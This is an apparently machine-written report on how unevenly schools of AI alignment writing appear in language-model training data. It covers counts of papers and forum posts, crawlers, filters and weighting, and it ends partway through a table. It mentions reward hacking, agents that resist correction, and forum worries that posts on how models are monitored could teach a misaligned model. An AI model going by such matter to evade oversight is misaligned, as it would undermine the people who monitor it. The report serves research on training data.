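# How unevenly schools of AI alignment thought appear in language models' training data, and what that may do to models' views

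## What are the schools, and how does their writing reach a language model?

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by predicting a very large body of existing text, piece by piece. Some of that text is about AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Writers on alignment disagree about what the problem is and how to solve it, and they publish in different places and in different quantities. Some of their views may therefore appear far more often than others in a model's training data, and the model's answers about AI risk may lean toward those views.

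### Five schools

In this report, a school is a body of writing on AI risk that shares methods, venues, vocabulary and a view of what the main problem is.

Prosaic safety starts from the systems that companies already build with ordinary machine learning and asks how to make them safe, mostly by experiment. The name reflects the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive through familiar methods, without any new insight into the nature of intelligence. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) says that a representative text, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned philosophical worries into a technical agenda. That text set out five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking (a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted), oversight of work too large or too hard for people to check, safe exploration,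 and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. Arb Research's 2025 review of technical AI safety loosely counted more than 500 people who adjust models by optimising their output. Others in the school probe models' internal workings or monitor their written reasoning. The school's work appears as preprints, blog posts and papers at general machine-learning conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to it, as *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out. Not all of the work concerns catastrophe. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data.

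Researchers in agent foundations use mathematics and philosophy to study what it would mean for any reasoning system, whatever its design, to have goals, make decisions and trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Some of them regard answers to these questions as necessary for alignment, while others in the field prefer "more prosaic approaches" (*Agent Foundations*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research). The representative text is *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Embedded Agency* contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. Emmy cannot hold a complete model of a world larger than herself, and her own choice is one of the facts about that world.

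One of their examples is an agent that can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, takes the $5 if it can prove that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Suppose there were a proof of the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0". The agent would eventually find the proof and take the $5. Both halves of the statement would then be true, the second because in logic an "if" claim is true whenever its condition is false. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and the agent can prove this in advance. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, is that whenever one can prove that a proof of P would imply P, one can prove P. The statement therefore does have a proof, and with enough time to search, the agent finds it and takes the smaller sum. This failure comes from how the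 agent reasons about choices it will not make, and studying it does not require a trained model.

Rationalist forum writing consists of essays and comments on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and related sites. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about human rationality, and much of the early debate on alignment took place there. According to Roytburg and Miller, he holds that any superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) derived from current methods will be uncontrollable and cause human extinction. Not every contributor goes so far, but loss of control is the school's central concern. In 2024, Ahmed and colleagues conducted an ethnography of the wider AI safety community through its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found close-knit networks,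 shared jargon and a risk that the community's ways of thinking would become uniform. Even within one site, however, posts differ. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of LessWrong, distinguishes abstract from tangible framings of AI risk.

Academic AI ethics studies the harms that AI systems already cause and who bears them. It draws on applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of technology, and its central terms are fairness, accountability and transparency. Safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, whereas ethics researchers, according to Roytburg and Miller, trace it to institutions and data that carry historical inequities into new systems. Ethics researchers therefore propose involving affected people in design, changing institutions, and regulating AI. The school's two main venues, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency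 (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both date from 2018.

Sceptical writing rejects or heavily discounts the claim that advanced AI may escape human control. Much of it appears in newspapers, interviews and talks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) takes its three arguments from popular media because hardly any scholarly publications develop the sceptical position rigorously. A 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon is one exception. A typical piece is *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), an article in The Conversation in which three of five experts answered no. Sceptics share a conclusion more than a method. Some consider superintelligence impossible, while others consider it merely a poor use of attention today. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey whose author opposes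 the sceptics, sorts their objections into six categories, including priorities, technical matters, ethics and bias.

### Rough borders

The borders between these schools are rough, so any count of their writing depends on where the counter draws them. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compares its classification of 4,317 research papers with Roytburg and Miller's classification of the same papers. It keeps the label for 81.1% of the papers they label ethics but only 27.3% of those they label safety, and it moves most of the other safety papers to "reliability" or general machine learning. The classifications differ because Roytburg and Miller count work on robustness, uncertainty and verification as safety. Under the narrower definition, the school of prosaic safety is much smaller in the same conference proceedings.

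Individual researchers also cross between schools. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, advises a planned journal of alignment research, and *An Alignment Journal* lists his profiles on Google Scholar, the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. Among authors with at least two papers in Roytburg and Miller's data, 51% count as "mixed" between safety and ethics. That figure overstates the amount of crossing, because a single keyword from the other field is enough to make an author mixed.

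The forums are a venue as much as a school. The Alignment Forum replaced an older Agent Foundations Forum, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *AI Alignment Forum*. It officially launched in October 2018 with Demski and Garrabrant's series on embedded agency and another on how machines might learn human values, and it has since published both experimental and theoretical work. The sceptical and ethics schools also overlap. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* cites Timnit Gebru, a leading figure in AI ethics, as a prominent critic of the preoccupation with existential risk. Many ethics researchers object that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI harms now.

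Still, the schools reflect a real division in the literature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how much each of about 3,500 safety and ethics papers engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. A reader, or a model, would learn about only one of the two fields from most of these papers.

### From web page to model

A language model's training corpus is the text it trains on. To build one, developers usually start with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Crawlers can easily collect public forum threads but may miss papers behind a paywall. One public dataset, *lesswrong 260509*, contains 45,933 LessWrong posts and 906,338 comments. It shows that anyone can collect the forum's text in bulk, but not that any particular developer has trained a model on it.

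Developers then filter the pages. They remove spam, menus, text in unwanted languages and text that scores badly on an automatic test of quality. They also remove duplicates, which matters for alignment writing because posts on the Alignment Forum also appear on LessWrong. Finally, they decide how much each source will contribute to the mix. They may upsample some sources, which means adding or repeating chosen text so that it makes up more of the training data.

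Each of these steps can change a school's share. Suppose two schools have each written a million words. A filter keeps 80% of the first school's words and 20% of the second's, and the developer trains the model on the first school's remaining text twice and the second's once. The model then sees 1.6 million words from the first school and 200,000 from the second, a ratio of eight to one. Other choices could just as easily shrink an imbalance in how much the schools wrote.

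Training on the corpus then happens in stages. In pretraining, the model acquires fluency and broad knowledge by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), as *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) describes. The pretraining text often runs to trillions of tokens, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). A few thousand essays on alignment are a tiny fraction of that text, although they may be a large fraction of the text about alignment.

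Midtraining is a shorter training run on selected text. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually one that mixes specialised material, such as code, mathematics and worked instructions, with general text. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), developers use this stage to improve mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long documents. Although none of these aims concerns opinions about AI, selecting text for good reasoning might unintentionally favour a school that writes long, explicit arguments or one that publishes technical papers.

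Post-training teaches the model to behave as an assistant, often with a dataset orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus. A model that has not gone through this stage is called a base model. Developers can use post-training to change how a model answers a question about AI risk without changing its pretraining data.

### Framing, crux and default crux

A text's framing is what it takes the problem to be, before it argues for any answer. Asked whether AI is dangerous, one writer might begin with the possibility that a highly capable system will pursue goals its makers did not intend and resist correction. Another might begin with a benefits claimant whom an algorithm has wrongly flagged for fraud, and ask who gets hurt and who is accountable. Roytburg and Miller draw this contrast between two fields, with AI safety treating alignment as a problem of control and AI ethics treating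 it as a problem of justice.

A crux is a disputed point that would change someone's conclusion if it were settled the other way. For the writer worried about control, the crux might be whether ordinary training can reliably produce a system that accepts correction. Good evidence that it does would leave that writer much less worried. It would barely change the other writer's mind, because people can still use a perfectly obedient system for unjust purposes. Her crux might be whether people have any effective means of redress when an agency's software misjudges them.

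A user may ask a language model the editor's question without naming a disputed point. The disputed point that the model then raises first is its default crux. A model that can describe every school accurately on request can still have a strong default, and many users will never ask for those descriptions.

### Three links

The suspicion that training data tilts models towards some schools depends on three claims: some schools write more than others, this imbalance remains in the training corpus, and the corpus shapes the model's output. If any of them is false, the inference fails, so each needs its own evidence.

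Bibliographies and forum archives can test the claim about the schools' output, provided that whoever does the counting defines the boundaries between schools. To learn what a developer kept, someone has to inspect a training corpus, or at least reconstruct how its filters and mixing weights treat each kind of source. Even a precise measurement of the corpus would leave open whether the model's answers follow its proportions, since post-training may override them and a rare text might strongly influence an answer if it closely resembles the question. To settle that, researchers need to change the training text and observe the effect, or compare a base model with the assistant made from it.

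Arb Research's catalogue of research agendas includes one on a closely related loop, in which stories about AI become training data and then influence how AI systems behave. The first planned step is to measure how much influence the existing stories have.

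## How much has each school written?

Several teams have counted parts of the writing on AI risk. Their rankings differ because each team defined the subject in its own way and chose its own unit, usually the paper or the forum post. Forum writing, safety papers and ethics papers each rank first in at least one count. None of the teams treated sceptical writing as a separate category.

### Early counts

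*AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) searched three scholarly databases for work published between 1985 and 2019. It treated AI ethics and AI policy as branches of AI safety, and its searches covered fairness, privacy and explainability as well as reward hacking and value alignment. Under this broad definition, *Expert Systems with Applications* had the most technical safety articles of any journal, with 249. The leading ethics journal, *AI and Society*, had 32. Reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a running system) attracted less work than most other topics.

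Juric and colleagues also point out that many of the field's ideas appear only on preprint servers, in blogs and in blog comments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a centre of agent foundations research, had decided for security reasons not to publish most of its work. Counts of published text therefore understate that school's research output, although web crawls used to train language models cannot collect unpublished work either.

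Riedel and Deibel were much more selective in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which covered transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They included a paper only if concern about such systems had motivated it and it probably would not have been written otherwise. That rule excluded most research on fairness and many papers on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model). They also excluded popular articles and books. The database had about 930 items, roughly 360 of which were formal research that safety-focused organisations had produced since 2016.

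Whether technical safety output grew from 2019 to 2020 depends on whether web content is counted. In Riedel and Deibel's database, formal papers fell from 92 to 82, but the total including blog posts and other web content rose from 125 to 161. They put little weight on the rise, because a typical post contains less research than a typical paper and they had collected posts haphazardly.

### The 2022 collection

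For *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected whole forums as well as papers. Their two main sources were 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They added 1,326 blog articles, 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, 420 newsletter summaries, 372 reports and 23 books. Output on the two main platforms grew from fewer than 20 items in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022.

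For comparison, the team also gathered text that they did not treat as alignment research, including 28,252 LessWrong posts on all subjects, 1,679 papers that the alignment papers cite, and 1,000 papers from a search for "quantum". Their total of 89.2 million tokens, or 53.6 million words, includes this text. They don't break the total down by source, so the alignment literature they found was smaller by an unknown amount.

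To look for natural groupings, Kirchner and colleagues used a model that converts a title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for similar texts. Forum posts often lack an abstract, so the team used the first few paragraphs instead. An algorithm then sorted the posts and papers into five clusters, a number the team chose. They named each cluster based on its most prolific writers and most common words.

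| Cluster | Subject | Items | Usual platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts for present and future alignment work | 988 | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | Learning what people want and respecting it | 670 | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | arXiv |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | arXiv |
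| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI | 383 | Alignment Forum |

The sizes add up to 3,201, more than the 2,845 posts and papers from the two platforms, so they are safer to read as proportions than as exact totals.

Alignment foundations, which the paper's appendix labels agent foundations, is the largest single cluster. However, the two clusters closest to prosaic safety, tool alignment and agent alignment, have 1,160 items between them, so applied work is larger than theory if they are counted together. Stuart Armstrong (154 items), Scott Garrabrant (95) and Abram Demski (94) wrote about a third of the foundations cluster, or somewhat less if they wrote some items jointly.

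The team's search was unlikely to find much academic ethics or sceptical writing. For arXiv papers, they started from Riedel and Deibel's database, which already excluded papers with no connection to transformative AI. They added papers from two other alignment bibliographies, an alignment newsletter and their own searches. In *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI*, their summary on LessWrong, they say they were "very conservative" in adding papers to limit false positives. They also chose blogs and recordings for their relevance to alignment research. Some ethics writing may have entered through the governance cluster, but the collection cannot be used to measure the size of the ethics school.

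### Posts, papers and megabytes

In the hand-collected data, the Alignment Forum had three times as many documents as arXiv. Kirchner and colleagues noticed that the number of arXiv papers dropped sharply after 2019, and suspected that the bibliographies they had searched were out of date. They trained a classifier to distinguish their 707 alignment papers from the papers they cite, applied it to every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section, and added the 4,621 papers it selected. With these included, the collection has about five arXiv papers for every two Alignment Forum documents.

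The classifier makes many mistakes. Given one alignment paper and one paper that alignment papers merely cite, it scores the alignment paper higher about three times out of four, so some of the 4,621 papers probably do not belong. Even so, the original three-to-one lead came partly from old bibliographies.

Volunteers at StampyAI, which runs a question-and-answer site about AI safety, maintain a successor to the collection, called *alignment-research-dataset*. In a 2024 copy, the arXiv file is larger than the Alignment Forum file. The dataset also has files for LessWrong and for the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. Adding those puts the forums ahead again, assuming no post appears in more than one file.

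| What is compared | Forums | arXiv | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, hand-collected (Kirchner and colleagues) | 2,138 | 707 | Forum, 3.0 to 1 |
| Documents, with the classifier's additions (Kirchner and colleagues) | 2,138 | 5,328 | arXiv, 2.5 to 1 |
| File size, Alignment Forum only (StampyAI) | 80.2 MB | 117 MB | arXiv, 1.5 to 1 |
| File size, all three forums (StampyAI) | 165.3 MB | 117 MB | Forums, 1.4 to 1 |

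The figures for 2022 and 2024 are not strictly comparable, because new posts and papers had appeared since 2022 and the volunteers made their own selection. *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, the documentation for the successor, describes its LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum files as "selected posts", so they hold only part of each site. File sizes also include each record's title, authors, date and link, and sometimes further fields, such as a paper's abstract or a post's vote count. The documentation warns anyone who trains a language model on the collection that its LessWrong posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk.

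Part of the reversal could occur without any change in the collection, because a count of documents treats a short post, a long paper and a book as one item each. The forum had three times as many documents as arXiv in the hand-collected data, so arXiv already had more text if its average paper was more than three times as long as the average post. Language models train on tokens, so the amount of text is a better measure of what they learn from than the number of documents.

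Counting only posts leaves out more than half of the text on LessWrong. The public dataset *lesswrong 260509*, crawled in May 2026, has about 60% more posts than Kirchner and colleagues collected four years earlier under slightly different rules. Its posts average 1,324 words and total about 61 million, while its comments average only 106 words but total about 96 million. LessWrong also covers many subjects besides AI, so neither total measures how much rationalists have written about AI risk.

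### Safety and ethics at twelve conferences

Roytburg and Miller counted peer-reviewed conference papers, a different part of the literature. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve venues between 2020 and 2025. Four venues cover AI and machine learning in general, and five cover natural language processing. The other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML (a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning). The count excludes forums and preprints. They left out preprints because preprints have not passed peer review, a paper might appear both on arXiv and at a conference, and finding every relevant paper on arXiv was not feasible.

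The search for relevant conference papers used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, taken from surveys of the two fields. The safety list includes "reward hacking", "power-seeking", "jailbreaking" and "interpretability". The ethics list includes "algorithmic bias", "surveillance technology", "hate speech" and "copyright". The search kept the 11,831 papers that had at least one keyword.

The keywords matched many irrelevant papers. In a test on 225 papers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the false-positive rate was 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore told a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to use the titles and abstracts to keep only papers whose main topic was safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

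The final count labels papers by the keywords they match, although the language model also assigned a field to each paper it kept. A paper that matches only safety keywords is "pure" safety, one that matches only ethics keywords is "pure" ethics, and one that matches both is "mixed". The count includes 2,874 pure safety papers (44.6%), 2,959 pure ethics papers (45.9%) and 609 mixed papers (9.5%).

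This method classifies papers by their vocabulary, which can differ from their purpose. For example, three papers could make the same argument about how to explain loan decisions to rejected applicants and still be classified differently. A paper whose only keyword is "interpretability" would count as safety, one with only "transparency" as ethics, and one with both as mixed.

The near tie also depends on the choice of venues. FAccT and AIES supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, while SaTML supplied only 112. If all the FAccT and AIES papers were pure ethics, removing those two conferences would leave 1,610 ethics papers against 2,874 safety papers. The totals cover only twelve conferences, not each school's full output. They omit journals, where ethics researchers also publish, and the preprints and forum posts that safety researchers rely on. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study of how far the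 two fields engage with each other also has nearly equal numbers of ethics and safety papers, but only because of how the researchers assembled the two sets.

Roytburg and Miller were mainly interested in who works with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorships link people in the same camp. The share is lower for each camp on its own, at 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, because a collaboration between the camps counts against both. Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that few people connect the camps. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random, so most of that concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors and would exist without any divide between the fields.

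### Where safety ends

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh define safety broadly in *AI Safety for Everyone*. In November 2023 they searched two indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research. A paper qualified if its title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as training or deployment. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following references from 11 influential papers.

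They then removed papers that did not focus on AI, that gave no clear reason for needing safe AI, or whose results applied only to a narrow use. This left 383 of the 2,783 candidates, about one in seven.

The 383 papers fall into eight groups by type of risk, and the largest group is on noise and outliers. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, includes papers on agents that modify their own code or resist correction, and some that discuss existential risk directly. Papers on agents whose goals differ from people's preferences are in the group on lack of control enforcement. Someone who used "AI safety" to mean only the danger of losing control would include parts of those two groups and exclude most of the other papers.

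Three imaginary papers show how the definitions differ. The first makes an image classifier more tolerant of wrongly labelled photographs. The second finds that a hiring program favours men. The third proves a theorem about when a rational agent would let people switch it off. Juric and colleagues would count all three as AI safety, since they searched for robustness, fairness and interruptibility. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would count the first and third if the writers gave a safety motive, but would probably miss the second unless its abstract used one of their three word stems. Riedel and Deibel would count the third, but would count the other two only if a concern about transformative AI had prompted them.

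A narrow definition therefore makes the safety school look both smaller and more concerned with catastrophe. Even with the wide definition, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found only 383 papers, because they left out forums and included only a few arXiv papers. They acknowledge that both choices exclude important parts of the field.

### Newer papers, and sceptical writing

An informal count from 2026 found many more safety papers. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a LessWrong post by a former quantitative trader, describes a database of nearly 4,000. The trader first asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to find safety papers and existing lists of them, which produced about 350. The trader then collected every paper that cited at least three of those, about 8,000 in all. Claude read and summarised the roughly 3,000 that it confidently judged to be about AI safety. The rest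 were added later.

The method favours work that resembles the first 350 papers and belongs to the same citation network. The post acknowledges that it under-represents blog posts and other work without an arXiv version. Agent foundations is probably the most under-represented, because most of the foundations work in the 2022 collection was on the Alignment Forum. The database is also smaller than the set of 4,621 arXiv papers that Kirchner and colleagues' classifier had selected by 2022. The two counts cover different years, but the comparison strengthens the suspicion that the classifier accepted too many papers.

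None of these methods could measure sceptical writing. Conference proceedings leave out newspapers, newsletters, books and talks, and scholarly indexes cover them poorly. A collection organised by platform would count a sceptical post on LessWrong as forum writing. Keywords do little to identify sceptical texts, because a writer who denies a danger usually has to name it. "Existential risk" is on Roytburg and Miller's list of safety keywords, so a conference paper that dismissed existential risk, and used none of the ethics keywords, would be classified purely as safety research. To count sceptical writing, a researcher would have to search the press and publishers' catalogues, then classify each text by its conclusions.

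## How much of that writing ends up in training corpora?

The leading AI companies do not publish their data mixes, so nobody outside them knows how much of each school's writing their models were trained on. Outsiders can still examine open corpora and trace how text gets into them. Forum posts and preprints get in more easily than newspaper columns, paywalled articles and books. Specialist writing on alignment as a whole is probably a tiny part of the text about AI in a model's training data.

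### What developers disclose

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires generative AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. According to a legal commentary by Sokhansanj, OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries, while xAI has sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

These summaries are too general to reveal any school's share. The business news site PYMNTS reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names a specific dataset or source. Both list broad categories, such as publicly available information, nonpublic data from partners, and data from users. A LessWrong post and a free ethics paper would both fall into the first category. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, says that Anthropic discloses collecting public pages with a general-purpose web crawler, while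 OpenAI does not specify its method.

Open-source developers are more transparent about their training data than big AI companies, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Most of the evidence on what corpora contain therefore comes from open corpora, and the big companies' corpora may differ.

### From publication to collection

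Text most often enters a training corpus through Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) report in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that filtered versions of the archive made up over 80% of the training text for GPT-3 and for Meta's Llama.

Common Crawl's archive is an incomplete and unrepresentative sample of the web. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, found that its largely automated process gives priority to domains that other sites often link to, and that it does not save complete copies of sites. The priority for often-linked domains probably favors a well-known forum over a researcher's personal page with a free copy of a journal article.

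The LessWrong post is easy to collect. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may visit. *Should we exclude alignment research from AI training*, a forum post about keeping safety research away from models, lists several sites whose files did not rule out language-model crawlers when it appeared, including LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, the Effective Altruism Forum and arXiv. The LessWrong post may also be copied on the Alignment Forum and on GreaterWrong, a mirror site. If a crawler had an independent 50% chance of finding each of the three copies, it would find at least one 87.5% of the time.

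Some forum users want to keep certain posts out of training data because a misaligned model could learn from them how people monitor it. One proposal is to add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to find and filter out those posts. Other users doubt that developers respect such requests. If developers did, corpora would mainly lose posts about monitoring and deception, so the remaining forum posts would underrepresent those topics.

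The arXiv preprint is also free to read. A crawler can find it, or a developer can add arXiv to the training data directly, as Meta reported doing for LLaMA 1.

A crawler can usually collect only the title and abstract of a paywalled journal article. The full text may still reach a corpus through a preprint on a site such as arXiv, a free copy on a university website, or a deal between the publisher and a developer. Paywalls probably affect academic ethics more than the other schools, because ethics researchers publish more in journals.

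Much sceptical writing appears in newspapers, which often block crawlers. In 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 34.2% of 3,668 news outlets blocked GPTBot, the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI, compared with 10.6% of the million most visited websites. Some newspapers make an exception for a company that has licensed their work. *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others, so a sceptical column in one of them might be in OpenAI's training data but not a competitor's. Publishers also have many other ways to refuse. According to *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, recommended thirteen techniques in March 2026.

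However, a block does not always keep a column out of the training data. Crawlers obey robots.txt voluntarily, although research that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite found that those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl did obey it. An owner who blocks GPTBot but not Common Crawl's crawler leaves the text in an archive that any developer can use. *Keeping content out of AI training datasets* makes a similar point about LLaMA 1, which Meta trained partly on two datasets derived from Common Crawl. A column on a site that blocks only the training crawler could also enter the training data if a user asked ChatGPT to open it and OpenAI later trained on that conversation.

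The full text of a book is usually not free online, so a developer has to license it, buy and scan it, or take it from a pirate library. Anthropic agreed to pay more than a billion dollars to settle authors' claims over pirated copies. Even if a sceptic's book is missing from the corpus, a model may still learn its main argument from reviews, interviews and excerpts.

### Filters, duplicates and extra weight

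Many of the filters that developers apply to web pages are simple and aim mostly at pornography and leftover menu text, according to Baack. Others are much more selective. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, an open English corpus that Hugging Face made from Common Crawl. To build the subset, Hugging Face had a language model score half a million snippets for educational quality, then trained a smaller model to predict those scores and used it to score hundreds of millions more. Only text that scored at least 3 out of 5 was kept. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb and found that only 9.7% of its tokens since 2022 reach that score.

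A filter like this could easily favour one school over another. A thorough explanation of reward hacking would probably pass, while a sarcastic column or a two-line forum comment might not. Nobody appears to have measured how much of each school's writing passes. Academic ethics faces a further risk because, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note, some rules against "undesirable" text disproportionately exclude writing from and about minorities. A paper on how moderation software treats slurs might be excluded under such a rule because it quotes them.

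Duplicate removal limits the advantage of cross-posting. If the removal works, the LessWrong post with three copies is still more likely to enter the corpus, but the model trains on it only once. Mirrors often surround the same text with different menus and comments, so a program that removes only identical pages would keep all three copies. The post would then count three times as much as a column that appears once.

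Giving a source extra weight can change which source contributes the most text. In the 2024 copy of StampyAI's dataset, the three forum files together are 1.4 times the size of the arXiv file. If a developer trained on the arXiv papers twice and the forum posts once, the arXiv papers would instead contribute about 1.4 times as much text as the forum posts. Developers have a reason to repeat scientific papers, since they want models that are good at science, but the leading developers do not publish how much weight they give each source.

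### A parallel case from political news

Nobody has measured whether crawler blocks change the mix of writing on AI risk, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied a similar question about political news. Using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, they found that 58.0% of politically neutral outlets blocked the crawler GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Outlets with high ratings for factual reporting also blocked it more often than those with low ratings (55.4% compared with 3.7%).

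They then classified about 15,000 websites by how often registered Democrats and Republicans shared links to them on Twitter. In September 2022, 2.6% of balanced sites and 3.0% of one-sided ones blocked Common Crawl's crawler. By 2025, 18.5% of balanced sites blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7% of strongly one-sided ones, and the pattern for Common Crawl's crawler was similar. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of FineWeb's tokens from strongly one-sided sites rose from 27.7% to 31.0%.

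Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that the blocks caused this rise. They also report much larger relative increases from before 2023 to after it, so the size of the shift is uncertain too.

The mix of writing on AI risk in training data could shift in the same way if newspapers with sceptical columns close their sites to crawlers while forums stay open. The effect might be modest, because in the news figures a large gap in blocking accompanied a change of only 3.3 percentage points. Blocks also don't remove text that crawlers have already saved. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, blocked Common Crawl from the same pages. Training data might therefore include many sceptical columns from 2021 and relatively few from 2025.

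### Counts by website

Researchers can examine some open corpora site by site. The best-known count covers C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl that many developers have used. In 2023 *The Washington Post* ranked C4's websites by number of tokens, and Gizmodo listed the top four: Google Patents (0.46% of all tokens), Wikipedia (0.19%), the document library Scribd (0.07%) and *The New York Times* (0.06%). C4 draws on so many sites that these four together supplied less than 0.8% of its tokens.

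*The Washington Post* also published a tool for looking up individual sites. In *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI chatbots sound smart*, the programmer Simon Willison describes using it to check his own blog, which ranked 106,649th, with 189,767 tokens, or 0.0001% of the corpus.

The same kind of lookup would work for the schools' main venues. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides figures for each domain in 96 Common Crawl snapshots, along with the web addresses in three filtered corpora: C4, RefinedWeb and CulturaX. With these, someone could count how many pages Common Crawl saved from lesswrong.com, alignmentforum.org, arXiv and the ethics conferences, and how many survived each filter. Nobody seems to have published that comparison. It would be an easy way to test whether forum writing gets into training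 corpora more easily, though it would miss papers and books that developers add from other sources.

### Have models trained on LessWrong?

Developers have had easy access to LessWrong's text. Besides the web crawlers that collect it, several people have packaged it for anyone to download. Harley-ml's *lesswrong* dataset, for example, contains 26,517 posts totaling 96.4 million tokens, and its listed uses are pretraining and fine-tuning. Neither this dataset nor the larger *lesswrong 260509* is evidence that developers have trained on the text.

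Forum users offer more direct evidence. One reported that Claude could give details of his LessWrong writing without searching the web. Another said that models could invent comments on a post under the names of prominent members, each with that member's typical style and topic.

A model may be able to describe a forum without having trained on its text, though. A model that can retell the story of Alexei and Emmy from *Embedded Agency* may have trained on the Alignment Forum posts, but it could just as easily have trained on the paper version, a newsletter's summary or a student's blog. Famous posts are the weakest test because so many other sites describe them. A model could also learn who writes on LessWrong and how they sound from news articles and critical essays.

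A better test would use an obscure comment that nobody has quoted elsewhere. If a model without web access could continue it word for word for several sentences, the model was almost certainly trained on a copy. The copy might come from a mirror site, but that would not matter for measuring the school's influence, because the words would be the same. Failure would prove little, since models cannot reproduce most text that appears only once in their training data. With an open corpus, a researcher can search for the comment directly instead.

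Leading models have very likely trained on some LessWrong text, given how easily crawlers can reach it and what users report. It is unknown how much of it they trained on or whether developers gave it extra weight.

### An estimate of scale

One experiment can be used to estimate how much specialist writing there is compared with all the other text about AI in a model's training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model on almost no text about AI, so they built a blocklist and applied it to 500 billion tokens of web text. It removed any document that contained certain terms, including "OpenAI", "large language models", "HAL 9000" and the names of safety organisations, or that combined a word such as "robot" with a negative one such as "kills". The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the corpus, or about 46.5 billion tokens.

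The alignment collection that Kirchner and colleagues assembled in 2022 has 89.2 million tokens. All of LessWrong, including comments, had about 157 million words in May 2026, or roughly 260 million tokens at the 2022 collection's ratio of tokens to words.

| Text | Tokens | Compared with the whole corpus | Compared with the flagged part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 alignment collection | 89.2 million | 0.02% | 0.2% |
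| All of LessWrong, May 2026 | about 260 million | 0.05% | 0.6% |

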